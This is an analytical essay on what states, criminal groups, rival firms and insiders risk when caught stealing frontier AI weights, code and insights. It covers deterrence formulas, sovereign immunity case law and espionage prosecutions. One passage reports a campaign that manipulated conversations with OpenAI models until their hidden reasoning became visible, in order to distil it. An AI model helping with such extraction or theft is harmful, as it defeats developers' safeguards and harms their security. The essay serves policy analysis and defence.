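# What states, criminals, rival firms and insiders risk when caught stealing frontier AI

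## Who steals AI assets, and how the risk of being caught enters the decision

Stealing frontier AI assets means copying an advanced AI model's trained parameters, the software around it or the research knowledge behind it without the owner's permission. Frontier models are those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their work attracts foreign intelligence services, criminal groups, competitors and some of their own employees.

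All of these attackers spend money on the operation, for staff, computers, tools and bribes, whether or not anyone notices the theft. They also risk prison, a lawsuit, sanctions or disgrace, but only if somebody discovers the theft and works out who did it. The attackers who spend the most do not necessarily risk the most. An intelligence service that spends millions on an operation may have nothing to fear from any court, while an engineer who copies files for free may lose a career and spend several years in prison.

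### What there is to steal

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), singles them out because they are the product of all the expensive computing power, data and research that go into a model. It compares reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with an estimated cost of less than half a cent to run a model on about 750 words of text. A thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of training. However, a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make copying easier to monitor.

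Source code, the programs that train a model and serve it to customers, takes up far less space, and many more people need it for their daily work. At OpenAI, anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many company projects, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a November 2026 Indian Express article that draws on five people familiar with the matter.

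Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes designs and data strategies for training, methods that improve a model after its initial training, and ways to run it faster or get better answers from it. It reports that such improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Some of the most valuable insights are also very compact. An overheard phone call could have leaked the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

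Different AI assets suit different thieves. Anyone with enough computers to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen insight can't be run, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would have gained a lasting advantage in building products, rather than a finished product, and would have needed computing power, data and engineers to use it. A state laboratory or rival developer could use such a secret itself, while a criminal gang would probably have to sell it.

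Under US law, any of these assets can be a trade secret, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Stealing one is economic espionage if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its instrument. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI staff warned their leaders for years about lax controls, and a defence lawyer could cite such warnings to argue that the company had not taken reasonable steps. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

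Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a borderline case of theft. RAND counts it among the ways to obtain a model's abilities, but the distiller takes no file. In October 2026 OpenAI described a campaign that had begun on 1 July and tried to reproduce the hidden reasoning of its models at scale. The operators manipulated conversations with the models until the reasoning became visible. They broke no encryption and compromised no database, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the operators to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, but could not determine whether all the operators belonged to one group. This is an accusation by the injured party, and the legal status of such conduct is much less settled than that of copying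 weights from a server.

### Four kinds of attacker

States steal through intelligence services, military units and groups that work for them. Sovereign immunity protects a state from being tried in another state's courts, with some exceptions, but it does not necessarily protect the people who carry out the theft.

Criminals steal AI assets to sell them, use them or extort their owners. The criminals considered here live in safe havens, countries that neither extradite nor seriously prosecute people who attack targets abroad. A hacker in the victim's own country lacks that protection and faces much the same risks as any other local thief.

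Rival firms want to close a technical gap or save on research. They have bank accounts, offices, contracts and a reputation to lose. Whether a court can reach these depends on where they are.

Insiders are employees and contractors who have legitimate access, so they rarely need to break in. Most live and work under their own names in the country whose laws they break, and their employers know their addresses.

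These kinds of attacker often work together, with one party (the agent) carrying out the theft for another (the principal). On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express, a member of the Saudi royal family who was regularly in touch with him had tried to hire him for an AI start-up in Saudi Arabia. No court has yet tested the charge or established whether anyone else was involved. If there was a principal, the engineer is still the one in custody, so the risks of a joint theft need to be assessed separately for each party.

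### Ranking attackers by means or by what they can lose

Security planners usually rank attackers by what they can do. RAND's 2024 report supplied the best-known scale, five levels of "operational capacity" from OC1 to OC5. The levels take account of headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sums them up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the definitions two years later for the protection of insights:

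| Level | People and time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal hacker groups, terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial espionage organisations |
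| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure developed over decades | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND puts criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders in the same category, OC3, because a robust defence against any of them takes a comparable investment, even though the measures overlap only in part. This grouping is sensible for planning defences but nearly useless for judging what a thief risks, since it puts an employee within easy reach of federal prosecutors on the same level as a gang that will never appear in court.

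RAND's work partly accounts for the risk of punishment. Its definitions list "legal cover" among the resources of OC4 and OC5 operations, treating protection from the law as a capability like the power to intercept communications. RAND also asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible 38 methods of attack were at each level, and told them to consider whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. The scores therefore already include fear of the consequences, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the other factors. And because each score represents the actor at that level who is most capable of the attack, it may reflect a gang's skill and leave out a nervous employee's caution.

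Ranking attackers by what they can lose gives a quite different order from RAND's scale, where state operations fill the top two levels and insiders sit one or two levels below them. On a first sorting, insiders have the most to lose, because their careers and liberty are at stake in the country where the police will be looking. Rival firms with customers and property in the victim's country come next, and those without them rank some way below. States and sheltered criminals seem to have the least to fear from a court, but for different reasons. States are exempt from the law, while sheltered criminals are fully subject to it but out of reach of arrest.

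### The record of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts, reports that no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. It also records other breaches at leading AI companies, such as an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

RAND's 2024 report appears to contradict them. It counts one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The cases are LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and somebody passed a copy on. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both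 leaks look more like breaches of trust than break-ins, so a count of thefts that includes only break-ins can leave them out.

No confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights appears to have become public between December 2025 and mid-November 2026. The closest case was at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions. Investigators traced one, which the company discovered on 6 October, to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group that took billing information and digital keys. In the other, on 23 and 24 October, intruders entered through an outside cloud provider, reached development machines and obtained datasets and other AI-related data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time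 in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, adds that in some cases the attackers in the earlier breach accessed partially created AI models. If they copied those models, this was a form of weight theft, but Fireworks hosts models for its customers, and neither account describes the unfinished models as a frontier developer's.

Other incidents that autumn involved secrets other than weights. The recorder at OpenAI, if the charge is true, was meant to capture conversations. *AI #192*, a commentary newsletter by thezvi, mentions that security testers got into Anthropic's workplace chat through flaws in third-party software. Thezvi knew of no major damage from the hacks of those weeks.

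The absence of recorded thefts offers little reassurance, at least about states. RAND notes that most operations by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. A count of detected cases must therefore understate the number of operations by the best attackers.

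Few known cases involve AI itself, so most of the evidence on what thieves risk has to come from other kinds of trade-secret theft and hacking. That evidence is biased because court records contain only people who were detected, identified and brought to court, who include many insiders but very few intelligence officers. Past behavior also may not carry over to AI. A government that regards frontier AI as decisive for its security might accept a scandal over stealing it that it would not have accepted over stealing turbine designs.

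### What counts as a cost of being caught

The non-monetary cost of a theft is what the attacker stands to lose if caught, as distinct from the operation's budget. The term is a little awkward because some of these losses are money. Suppose a rival firm pays hackers $2 million, and a court later orders it to pay the victim $200 million in damages (both figures are invented). The $2 million is budget, because the firm would have spent it even if the theft had stayed secret. The firm pays the damages only because it was caught, so they count as non-monetary cost, as would a fine.

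The same test can be used to classify some less obvious costs. As an example of how attacks are usually priced, RAND mentions that a tool for breaking into a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. That expense belongs in the budget. So does the loss of the tool if the victim notices the intrusion and closes the hole, because the loss makes the next operation more expensive and happens even if nobody learns who the attacker was. For states this loss can be larger than it looks because, as RAND points out, they reuse such tools across many operations, which keeps the added cost of any single attack well below the full cost of developing the tools.

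The non-monetary cost consists of exposure cost and penalties. Exposure cost is the loss that follows from public identification alone, without any arrest or judgment. For example, customers may leave a firm that the press has named as a thief, and an engineer may never find another job in the field. Penalties are losses that an authority has to impose, such as a prison term, a fine or an order to stop selling a product. An attacker whom no authority can reach avoids these penalties but may still suffer from exposure.

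Bengio and colleagues write that those who misuse stolen weights would not face the reputational, legal or commercial constraints that bind legitimate developers. This describes an anonymous gang well but not a rival firm, since a company that built its products on stolen weights would still have customers and investors to lose and regulators to answer to.

### Punishment and denial

A would-be thief with a cool head goes ahead if

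p × G > B + C,

where G is what the stolen asset would be worth to the thief, p the chance that the theft succeeds, B the budget and C the expected non-monetary cost. Defenders can change the decision from either side. Deterrence by denial discourages theft by making it unlikely to succeed: it lowers p, and usually raises B as well. Deterrence by punishment discourages it by threatening consequences afterwards, which raises C.

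RAND's scale is useful for denial, which means preventing a theft from succeeding. For each level of operational capacity, the report defines a security level that would likely stop such an operation. A defender who wants to stop ten professionals with a million dollars does not need to know which country they live in. Some security measures can also help identify the thief. A log of who opened which file may set off an alarm in time to stop the copying, and investigators may later use it to identify the person who did it.

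Denial works even on attackers who do not weigh consequences. A threat of punishment does not deter a thief who has never heard of it, doubts it, or expects to get away. Punishment, however harsh, can protect weights only if the thief anticipates it, because nobody can recall them once copies are circulating.

Experts still want deterrence. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research to rank what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets ranked first in importance. Two measures that only make theft harder, hardware that shields weights while a model is running and a tamper-proof module to hold them, came fourth and eighth. The paper describes the strategy as signalling a "credible commitment to defending AI assets",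 which could mean threatening retaliation or just improving security. Because the strategy is aimed at states, which other countries' courts generally cannot try, any punishment would have to come from somewhere other than a criminal court.

### The expected cost of being caught

Several things have to go wrong for a thief before a penalty bites, and they have to go wrong in order. Somebody must detect the theft. Somebody must then attribute it, which means establishing which person, firm or state carried it out, well enough to act on it. From that moment the thief can suffer exposure. For a penalty to follow, an authority must also have reach, the ability to carry the penalty out against an attacker it has identified. The expected cost is

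C = d × a × (E + r × L),

where d is the chance of detection, a the chance of attribution given detection, r the chance of reach given attribution, E the exposure cost and L the loss if the penalty is carried out. E stands outside the multiplication by r because exposure needs nobody's cooperation. If r is zero, a cost of d × a × E remains. If any of the first two chances is zero, nothing remains.

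The chances of detection and attribution depend partly on what is stolen. Monitoring may detect terabytes leaving a data centre, but not an idea that an engineer remembers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some insights are virtually invisible from outside the organisation that uses them. A victim could therefore examine a competitor's product and fail to recognise its own technique. Stolen weights may be easier to trace. Bengio and colleagues describe methods for giving a model unique identifying behaviours, and others for inferring whether one model descends from another. However, thieves have a strong reason to modify a stolen model, and making identifying behaviours survive modification is an unsolved problem.

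Reach depends on the penalty as much as on the attacker. Prison requires custody of a person, and damages require assets that a court can seize. A government can impose some other penalties without either. The US Commerce Department can add a company to its Entity List, the list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) provides for sanctions on foreigners who commit or benefit from significant trade-secret theft. For the same attacker, r can therefore be tiny for one penalty and large for another. If an attacker faces several penalties, the formula adds up r × L for each.

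Delay reduces the weight an attacker gives to L, because people and firms care less about a distant loss than an immediate one. The usual way to express this is to divide L by (1 + i) to the power t, where t is the number of years until the penalty and i is the attacker's yearly discount rate. A penalty five years away counts for 0.62 L at a rate of 10 per cent, and for only 0.27 L at 30 per cent. In AI, delay can also weaken court orders that forbid the use of a stolen secret. Some algorithmic insights keep their value for years, others only for weeks, and an order that arrives after the technique is obsolete takes nothing away from the thief.

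An invented example shows how the chances combine. An employee and a criminal in a safe haven each steal the same file from the same developer, and the law sets the same penalty L for both. For simplicity, the example assumes that exposure harms neither of them, so E is zero.

| | Detection (d) | Attribution (a) | Reach (r) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.432 L |
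| Sheltered criminal | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.015 L |

The criminal's penalty would have to be about 29 times as severe as the insider's to deter the criminal as much. If the insider faces five years in prison, the criminal would have to face 144 years. No prison term can be that severe, and doubling or tripling the maximum sentence would hardly change the criminal's decision.

Nearly all of the gap comes from reach. The insider's chance of attribution is 1.8 times the criminal's, but the chance of reach is 16 times as high. If investigators detected every theft and identified every thief, the criminal's expected cost would rise from 0.015 L to 0.05 L, still less than an eighth of what the insider faces under ordinary investigators. If instead the criminal's country handed over half of the offenders whom other countries identified, the cost would rise to 0.15 L with no improvement in detection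 or attribution. Exposure could also close the gap in principle, but E would have to be about 1.4 times L, meaning that being publicly named would have to hurt the criminal more than the prison term.

The formula treats doubling the penalty as equal to doubling the chance of suffering it. Research on punishment suggests that certainty deters more than severity, so the formula probably overstates how much long sentences deter. Attackers also act on the chances they perceive, which may be wrong. An employee who wrongly believes that nobody reads the access logs sets d close to zero and goes ahead, and the real value of d matters only afterwards. An attacker who takes the threat seriously may give up, or may switch to a method or a middleman that carries less risk, a shift known as displacement.

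It also describes a single theft, which suits an employee who will steal only once. States steal routinely. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 operations a year at the OC4 level. If each operation had only a 2 per cent chance of being detected and attributed (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one exposure in 100 operations would be 87 per cent. A state that steals on this scale has to expect to be named, probably every year, and will have decided to accept that well before any particular operation.

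## Sovereign immunity: what protects states, and what they still risk

There is a respectable argument that no threat of punishment can deter a state from stealing AI, even if other governments publicly name it every year. The argument has four premises:

1. The victim cannot sue the state.
2. Nobody can arrest the officers who carry out the theft.
3. Exposure costs the state little.
4. Any retaliation strong enough to hurt the state also hurts the victim's own country.

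In the formula for the expected cost C, the first two premises imply that reach (r) is close to zero for any penalty a court can impose, and the third implies that the exposure cost (E) is small. The fourth is that even though r could be high for penalties that need no court, such as sanctions, the government that would have to impose them has reasons not to. If all four premises hold, C stays near zero even when investigators detect and attribute every theft, and the only deterrence left is deterrence by denial, which means making theft harder to carry out.

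Court records are a fairly good test of the first two premises. The other two depend on how governments behave, and much of the evidence comes from one episode between the United States and China in the years after 2014.

### Suing a foreign state

Until 1952 the US State Department generally held that foreign states had absolute immunity in American courts. As more foreign governments did business in the country, the department moved to a "restrictive theory", under which states are immune for their public acts but not their commercial ones. Congress wrote this theory into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA) of 1976, which makes foreign states immune from civil suits unless one of several exceptions applies. *The First "State Sponsor of Mass IP Theft"* (Feith, 2024) explains that a state's property has a separate immunity, so a plaintiff can win a case and still be unable to seize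 anything.

Two of the exceptions look promising for a company whose files a foreign intelligence service has copied. The first, the tort exception, allows claims for money when a wrongful act by a foreign state or its officials causes injury, death, or damage to or loss of property in the United States. Two appeals courts have read this exception so narrowly that it offers little to victims of hacking, although a theft from a server in California seems to fit it.

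In 2017, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. dismissed Doe (Kidane) v. Ethiopia. Kidane, a pseudonym, was an American citizen living in Maryland who had received asylum from Ethiopia in the 1990s. He opened an email attachment that allegedly installed FinSpy, a surveillance program available only to government agencies, which recorded what he and his family did on the computer and communicated with a server in Ethiopia. The court dismissed the suit because the "entire tort", including the act that causes the injury, has to take place in the United States. The infection was completed in Maryland, but the intent to spy was formed abroad and the software was programmed there. The National Law Review concludes that a foreign government may be immune from such a suit as long as it forms its intent abroad, as governments normally do.

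Three years later the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, decided Broidy v. Qatar. Elliott Broidy, a businessman who had criticised Qatar, claimed that it had organised the hacking of his company's servers and passed the contents to journalists. The court rejected his suit on a different ground, as the law firm Curtis explains in *The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit Upholds Qatar's Sovereign Immunity* (2021). The tort exception does not cover "discretionary functions", meaning a government's policy choices, even if it abuses its discretion. A government loses this protection if it does something the law specifically forbids, but only its own law, and possibly international law, counts for this purpose, not American law. The court found that Qatar's hacking laws did not bind agents acting on official orders, and that international law on peacetime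 espionage was too disputed to impose a clear duty. Curtis points out that this reasoning may protect states more broadly than a test of where the hacking took place.

These two rulings matter for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, and a plaintiff suing a foreign state can also file in Washington. A theft carried out by a human agent on American soil, for example by planting a recorder in an office, might satisfy the entire-tort rule more easily than a remote intrusion would. The D.C. court distinguished Kidane's case from two killings, a murder in California directed by a Taiwanese admiral and a car bombing in Washington by Chilean agents, because the wrongful acts in those killings had occurred in the United States. But the discretionary-function problem would remain, and the defendant could also argue that the developer has lost no property because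 it still has its file.

### Theft as a commercial activity

The second exception removes immunity when a suit is based on a state's commercial activity in the United States, or on commercial activity elsewhere that has a direct effect in the United States. Under the Act, whether an activity is commercial depends on its nature rather than its purpose. A government that issues bonds acts commercially even if it needs the money for its army.

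Broidy argued that hacking was commercial because private parties do it too. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It also gave no weight to Qatar's contracts with American firms, since the contracts themselves had not harmed Broidy. Hiring private hackers therefore does not make an intelligence operation commercial. But the judges left open the possibility that stealing trade secrets could be. In a later opinion of the same court, *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd*, Collins (2025) notes that they distinguished Qatar's conduct from "stealing the trade secrets of a 'commercial rival'" and using them against that rival. Whether espionage is sovereign or commercial therefore depends partly on what the state does with the information.

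A remark in Broidy suggests that stealing a trade secret for commercial use could fall under the commercial activity exception, but no such theft was before the court, and a later panel might treat the remark as an aside. Suppose a security ministry copies the weights of a Californian developer's best model. If it runs them in its own data centre to find holes in foreign software, this looks like intelligence work, and the ministry is immune. If it sells access to the model in competition with the developer, the exception probably applies. The most likely case falls between these two, where the ministry steals the weights and a separate company earns the money. The plaintiff would have to link the company's business to the ministry's theft, and a foreign intelligence service would hold most of the evidence.

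Plaintiffs who get past immunity still face practical obstacles. Feith reports that court papers naming the Chinese government as a defendant are not served, even though China has signed the treaty on serving documents abroad. Chinese companies that receive papers ignore demands for evidence, and plaintiffs who win have trouble collecting. The first premise therefore holds for nearly every theft by a state's own agencies, partly because of the law and partly for practical reasons that changing the law would not remove.

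### Proposals to amend the Act

Congress can change the rule, since foreign sovereign immunity in the US is a matter of "grace and comity" and not a constitutional right. It has already removed immunity from states that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. Feith wants a similar list of "state sponsors of mass IP theft", starting with China. A listed state would lose its immunity in suits over trade secrets, patents, copyrights and trademarks. It would also be liable for thefts by its agents, among whom he includes spies, state-owned enterprises, private companies under Communist Party control and members of talent-recruitment programmes. Plaintiffs who won could seize the commercial assets of the state and its companies.

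This last part gives the proposal some force. Chinese businesses held $282 billion in assets in the United States in 2021, according to research that Feith cites, and a court can reach those assets more easily than it can reach an intelligence officer. Feith does not expect China to stop stealing, and he thinks Beijing might order its companies to move assets out of the country. But he thinks this would take years and that plaintiffs could still intercept payments owed to the companies.

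Earlier proposals were blunter. A 2021 bill would have removed China's immunity from all legal claims, but would not have made it liable for thieves working on its behalf. Frazier and Frazier suggested that the US government sue over secrets related to national security and collect from the US debt that China holds. In *Bubbles over Barriers* (2022), Silow considers the earlier proposals for a cyber exception too broad. He would remove immunity only for attacks on human rights activists or trade secrets, and would apply the exception to both states and the contractors they hire.

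A narrow exception would carry less legal risk for the United States, a point its supporters could make more of. The US government spies on a very large scale, and other countries can copy American law. An exception for all hacking would therefore invite foreign courts to hear cases against American intelligence agencies, while an exception for stealing trade secrets to benefit companies would cover conduct that Washington says it does not engage in. But the narrower the exception, the more easily a state that steals AI can avoid it by saying that it wanted the model for its army. None of these proposals has become law.

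### State-owned companies under criminal charges

Immunity protects a state-owned company much less than it protects the state itself. Prosecutors established this in two long cases against a Turkish bank and a Chinese metals group.

The bank, Halkbank, was charged with helping Iran evade US sanctions. It argued that the FSIA protected it because the Turkish state owned it. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that federal courts can try foreign states and their companies for crimes, and that the Act gives them no immunity in criminal proceedings. It sent the case back to the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, to decide whether an older, judge-made immunity under the common law might still apply. The Second Circuit held that this immunity did not protect the bank. It had already treated the bank's conduct as commercial in a previous ruling (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The Supreme Court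 declined to take the case a second time.

United States v. Pangang raised the question in a trade-secrets case. In the 1990s the Chinese government made it a priority to produce titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, plastics and paper, by a clean process that the American company DuPont would not sell. According to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, prosecutors said Chinese officials then enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, who recruited DuPont employees to steal the technology. Prosecutors said that between 1998 and 2011 Liew made contracts worth about $28 million with Pangang Group and its subsidiaries, which used his information to design production lines.

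In April 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected the companies' claim to immunity. Judge Collins, writing for a unanimous panel, explained that a defendant must be the kind of body that can have immunity, and that the immunity must cover what it did. Pangang failed the first condition. A company meets it only if its functions are comparable to those of a government department, and on the record before the court, Pangang was an ordinary producer of steel and other metals. The Chinese state's ultimate control of the company did not change the result.

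The companies replied that espionage is something states do and that the pigment was a national priority. The court answered that industrial espionage does not become a government function just because it benefits the wider economy. It contrasted the companies with a navy's oil supplier, to which an earlier court had granted immunity. By the same reasoning, a state-owned company that sells a chatbot would struggle to claim immunity from prosecution, while a state-owned laboratory that builds models only for the armed forces would have a much better case.

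TLB's *Ninth Circuit Addresses Common Law Immunity from Criminal Prosecution* (2025), an analysis on a transnational litigation blog, agrees with both results because neither the bank nor the metals group was exercising governmental functions. But it questions how much weight the New York court gave to the government's wishes. That court began by deferring to the executive, reasoning that a decision to prosecute shows that the government considers the defendant not to be immune. The Ninth Circuit reached its own conclusion first and mentioned deference at the end. A rule of deference would let the prosecuting government decide how much protection the defendant has.

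Private contractors are in a weaker position than state-owned companies. NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells the Pegasus spyware to governments, tried to claim its clients' immunity when WhatsApp sued it over the hacking of about 1,400 devices. The Ninth Circuit refused in 2021. The protections in American courts now look roughly like this:

| Defendant | Civil suit | Criminal charges |
|---|---|---|
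| The state and its ministries | Immune unless an exception applies | Unsettled; prosecutors charge companies and people instead |
| Company that the state directly owns | Immune unless an exception applies | Immune at most if it works like a government department |
| Company that the state owns through other companies | Generally outside the Act | Immune at most if it works like a government department |
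| Private contractor | No immunity under the Act, at least in the Ninth Circuit | Open to prosecution |

The Pangang trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later, the Justice Department dismissed the charges "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring them again, and gave no reason. Sidley notes that the government's burden of proof was heavy because the conduct went back decades and crossed borders. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ's Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), called it "highly unusual" for the government to decide that it cannot go on once such a case has reached a jury.

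Ritti (2026), in *US espionage prosecution of China's Pangang Group collapses, but caselaw endures*, suggests that people may remember the case more for its precedents than for its ending. Those precedents help future prosecutors, but they would not deter a company planning a theft today. Pangang's managers lost every argument about immunity, yet the companies escaped conviction, while Liew, who lived in California, got 15 years in prison. The companies had first spent years disputing whether the government had properly delivered the summonses, and judges repeatedly agreed with them until the rules changed in 2016. Prosecutors charged them in 2012, so a conviction in 2026 would have come 14 years later. A company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year would value a penalty 14 years away at only 26 per cent of its face value, and one that discounts at 30 per cent a year would value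 it at less than 3 per cent.

### Arresting officers and contractors

An officer who is already in custody can't rely on such a delay. The state's immunity does not automatically cover the people who work for it, and American prosecutors have charged quite a few of them. If an officer has diplomatic status, however, the host country can usually only expel them.

In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398, a Chinese army hacking unit, with intrusions and economic espionage. A report the year before had linked the unit to the hacking of 115 US-based organisations. According to Feith, the indictment concerned six American companies with substantial business in China, and alleged that the army had passed the stolen secrets to their Chinese competitors. All five officers were in China, and none has stood trial.

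Xu Yanjun was a career officer in China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, who tried to obtain aircraft-engine technology from GE Aviation. The FBI learned of his contact with a GE engineer and used it to lure him to Belgium, where police arrested him in April 2018. Belgium extradited him that autumn, an American jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in November 2022. He had served less than seven years, counting from his arrest, when the United States sent him home in November 2024 in a prisoner exchange that freed three Americans.

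The third case, still open when last reported, is against Xu Zewei, a contractor rather than an officer. The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* accuses him of breaking into a Texas university's network in February 2020 and taking the mailboxes of COVID-19 researchers whom an officer of the Shanghai state security bureau had chosen. He allegedly later took part in HAFNIUM, a campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email servers and compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. Italian police detained him in Milan on 3 July 2025 as he got off a plane from China. ANSA's *Italy extradites Chinese 'hacker' to the United States* reports that Italy's highest court of appeal rejected his lawyers' petition on 16 April 2026, and he arrived in Houston later that month.

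Xu Zewei pleaded not guilty and insists that the Italian police arrested the wrong man (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*). He faces nine counts, some carrying up to 20 years each. Court papers examined by RIA Novosti set a jury trial for 6 July 2026 (*Обвиняемый в кибершпионаже китаец предстанет перед судом в Хьюстоне*, 2026). No verdict or change of plea appears to have been made public since. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, is at large, and the security officers who allegedly gave the orders are not defendants in the case.

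These cases differ in how likely the accused is to travel. He can be extradited only if he visits a country that will arrest him, the police there act in time, and the courts agree. To use invented figures, a contractor who likes foreign holidays might have a 50 per cent chance of making such a trip. If half of those trips lead to arrest and extradition, his r is 0.25. An officer whose employer controls his passport might have a 4 per cent chance of making the trip, which gives an r of 0.02, even though the same law applies to both.

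Prosecutors also have to choose between exposing a thief and catching him. The 2014 indictment was public from the start, so it embarrassed the Chinese government, but it also let the five officers know which countries to avoid. The indictment of Xu Zewei stayed sealed until Italian police had him. A sealed charge embarrasses no one while it stays sealed, but it leaves the chance of arrest much higher than a public one does.

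The second premise is therefore not true in general. An FBI official said after Xu Zewei's extradition that other contractors who do this work "face the same risk". But prison punishes the agent, and affects the state he worked for only indirectly. The state loses a trained employee, may worry about what he will tell his captors, and may have to give something up to get him back. If enough contractors were scared off, those who remained could charge more, and the state would need a larger budget B. Nobody seems to have shown that this has happened. The Justice Department describes an extensive network of private companies in China that hack for profit and sell what they find to the government, which suggests that many people are still willing to take the risk.

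### What happened after the 2014 indictment

The third premise, that exposure costs a state little, is harder to test. The best test came after the Unit 61398 indictment, when the United States put several kinds of pressure on China within about 18 months. In the summer of 2015, American newspapers reported that the White House was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. That September, during a state visit to Washington, President Xi Jinping and President Obama announced an understanding that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a competitive advantage.

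FireEye, an American security company, published the best-known measurement in June 2016. It reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests, and counted 262 successful intrusions since early 2013, including 182 against organisations in the United States. The monthly number fell from dozens in 2013 to a handful by spring 2016, a drop of roughly 90 per cent.

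It would be natural to credit the understanding, but the decline had begun around the middle of 2014, more than a year before it. CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, also reported that hackers linked to China had tried to break into several American technology and pharmaceutical companies within weeks of the announcement. FireEye itself named several causes, including Xi's reforms of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese operations and American pressure. At least four explanations are in circulation, and they lead to different expectations:

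| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of indictment and exposure | A fall soon after May 2014, above all in army hacking | The fall began at about that time |
| The understanding, backed by the threat of sanctions | A fall after September 2015, in commercial theft only | The fall was already well under way, though it continued |
| Military reform and a campaign against corruption | A lasting shift of work away from army units | Later prosecutions often concern the Ministry of State Security and its contractors |
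| Better concealment | Fewer detected intrusions without fewer thefts | A count of detected intrusions cannot settle this |

The last row is a serious problem for any claim of success. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, which were mainly against its own customers. A thief who responds to an indictment by becoming more careful lowers d and a in the formula and keeps stealing. On a graph of detected intrusions, this displacement looks much the same as deterrence.

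Whatever caused the lull, it did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said publicly that China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two members of APT10, a group it tied to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their customers. The intrusions alleged in Xu Zewei's indictment began a little over a year later.

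Even a temporary lull in theft could be useful in AI. At the pace of improvement that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, a developer that loses nothing for two years would by then need only an eighth of the computing power to get the same result. This is perhaps the best argument for using the 2015 understanding as a model, but it assumes that thefts fell about as much as detected intrusions did.

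### For and against indicting people who will not appear

The return of the hacking started a debate about indictments that continues today. In December 2018, Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, and Robert Williams called the strategy a failure because the officials who began it had promised deterrence and the theft had continued. Worse, they argued, repeatedly charging people who never appear in court may show how little the United States can do. Silow considers indictments, sanctions and diplomacy important but insufficient to curb the attacks, so he wants to let victims sue.

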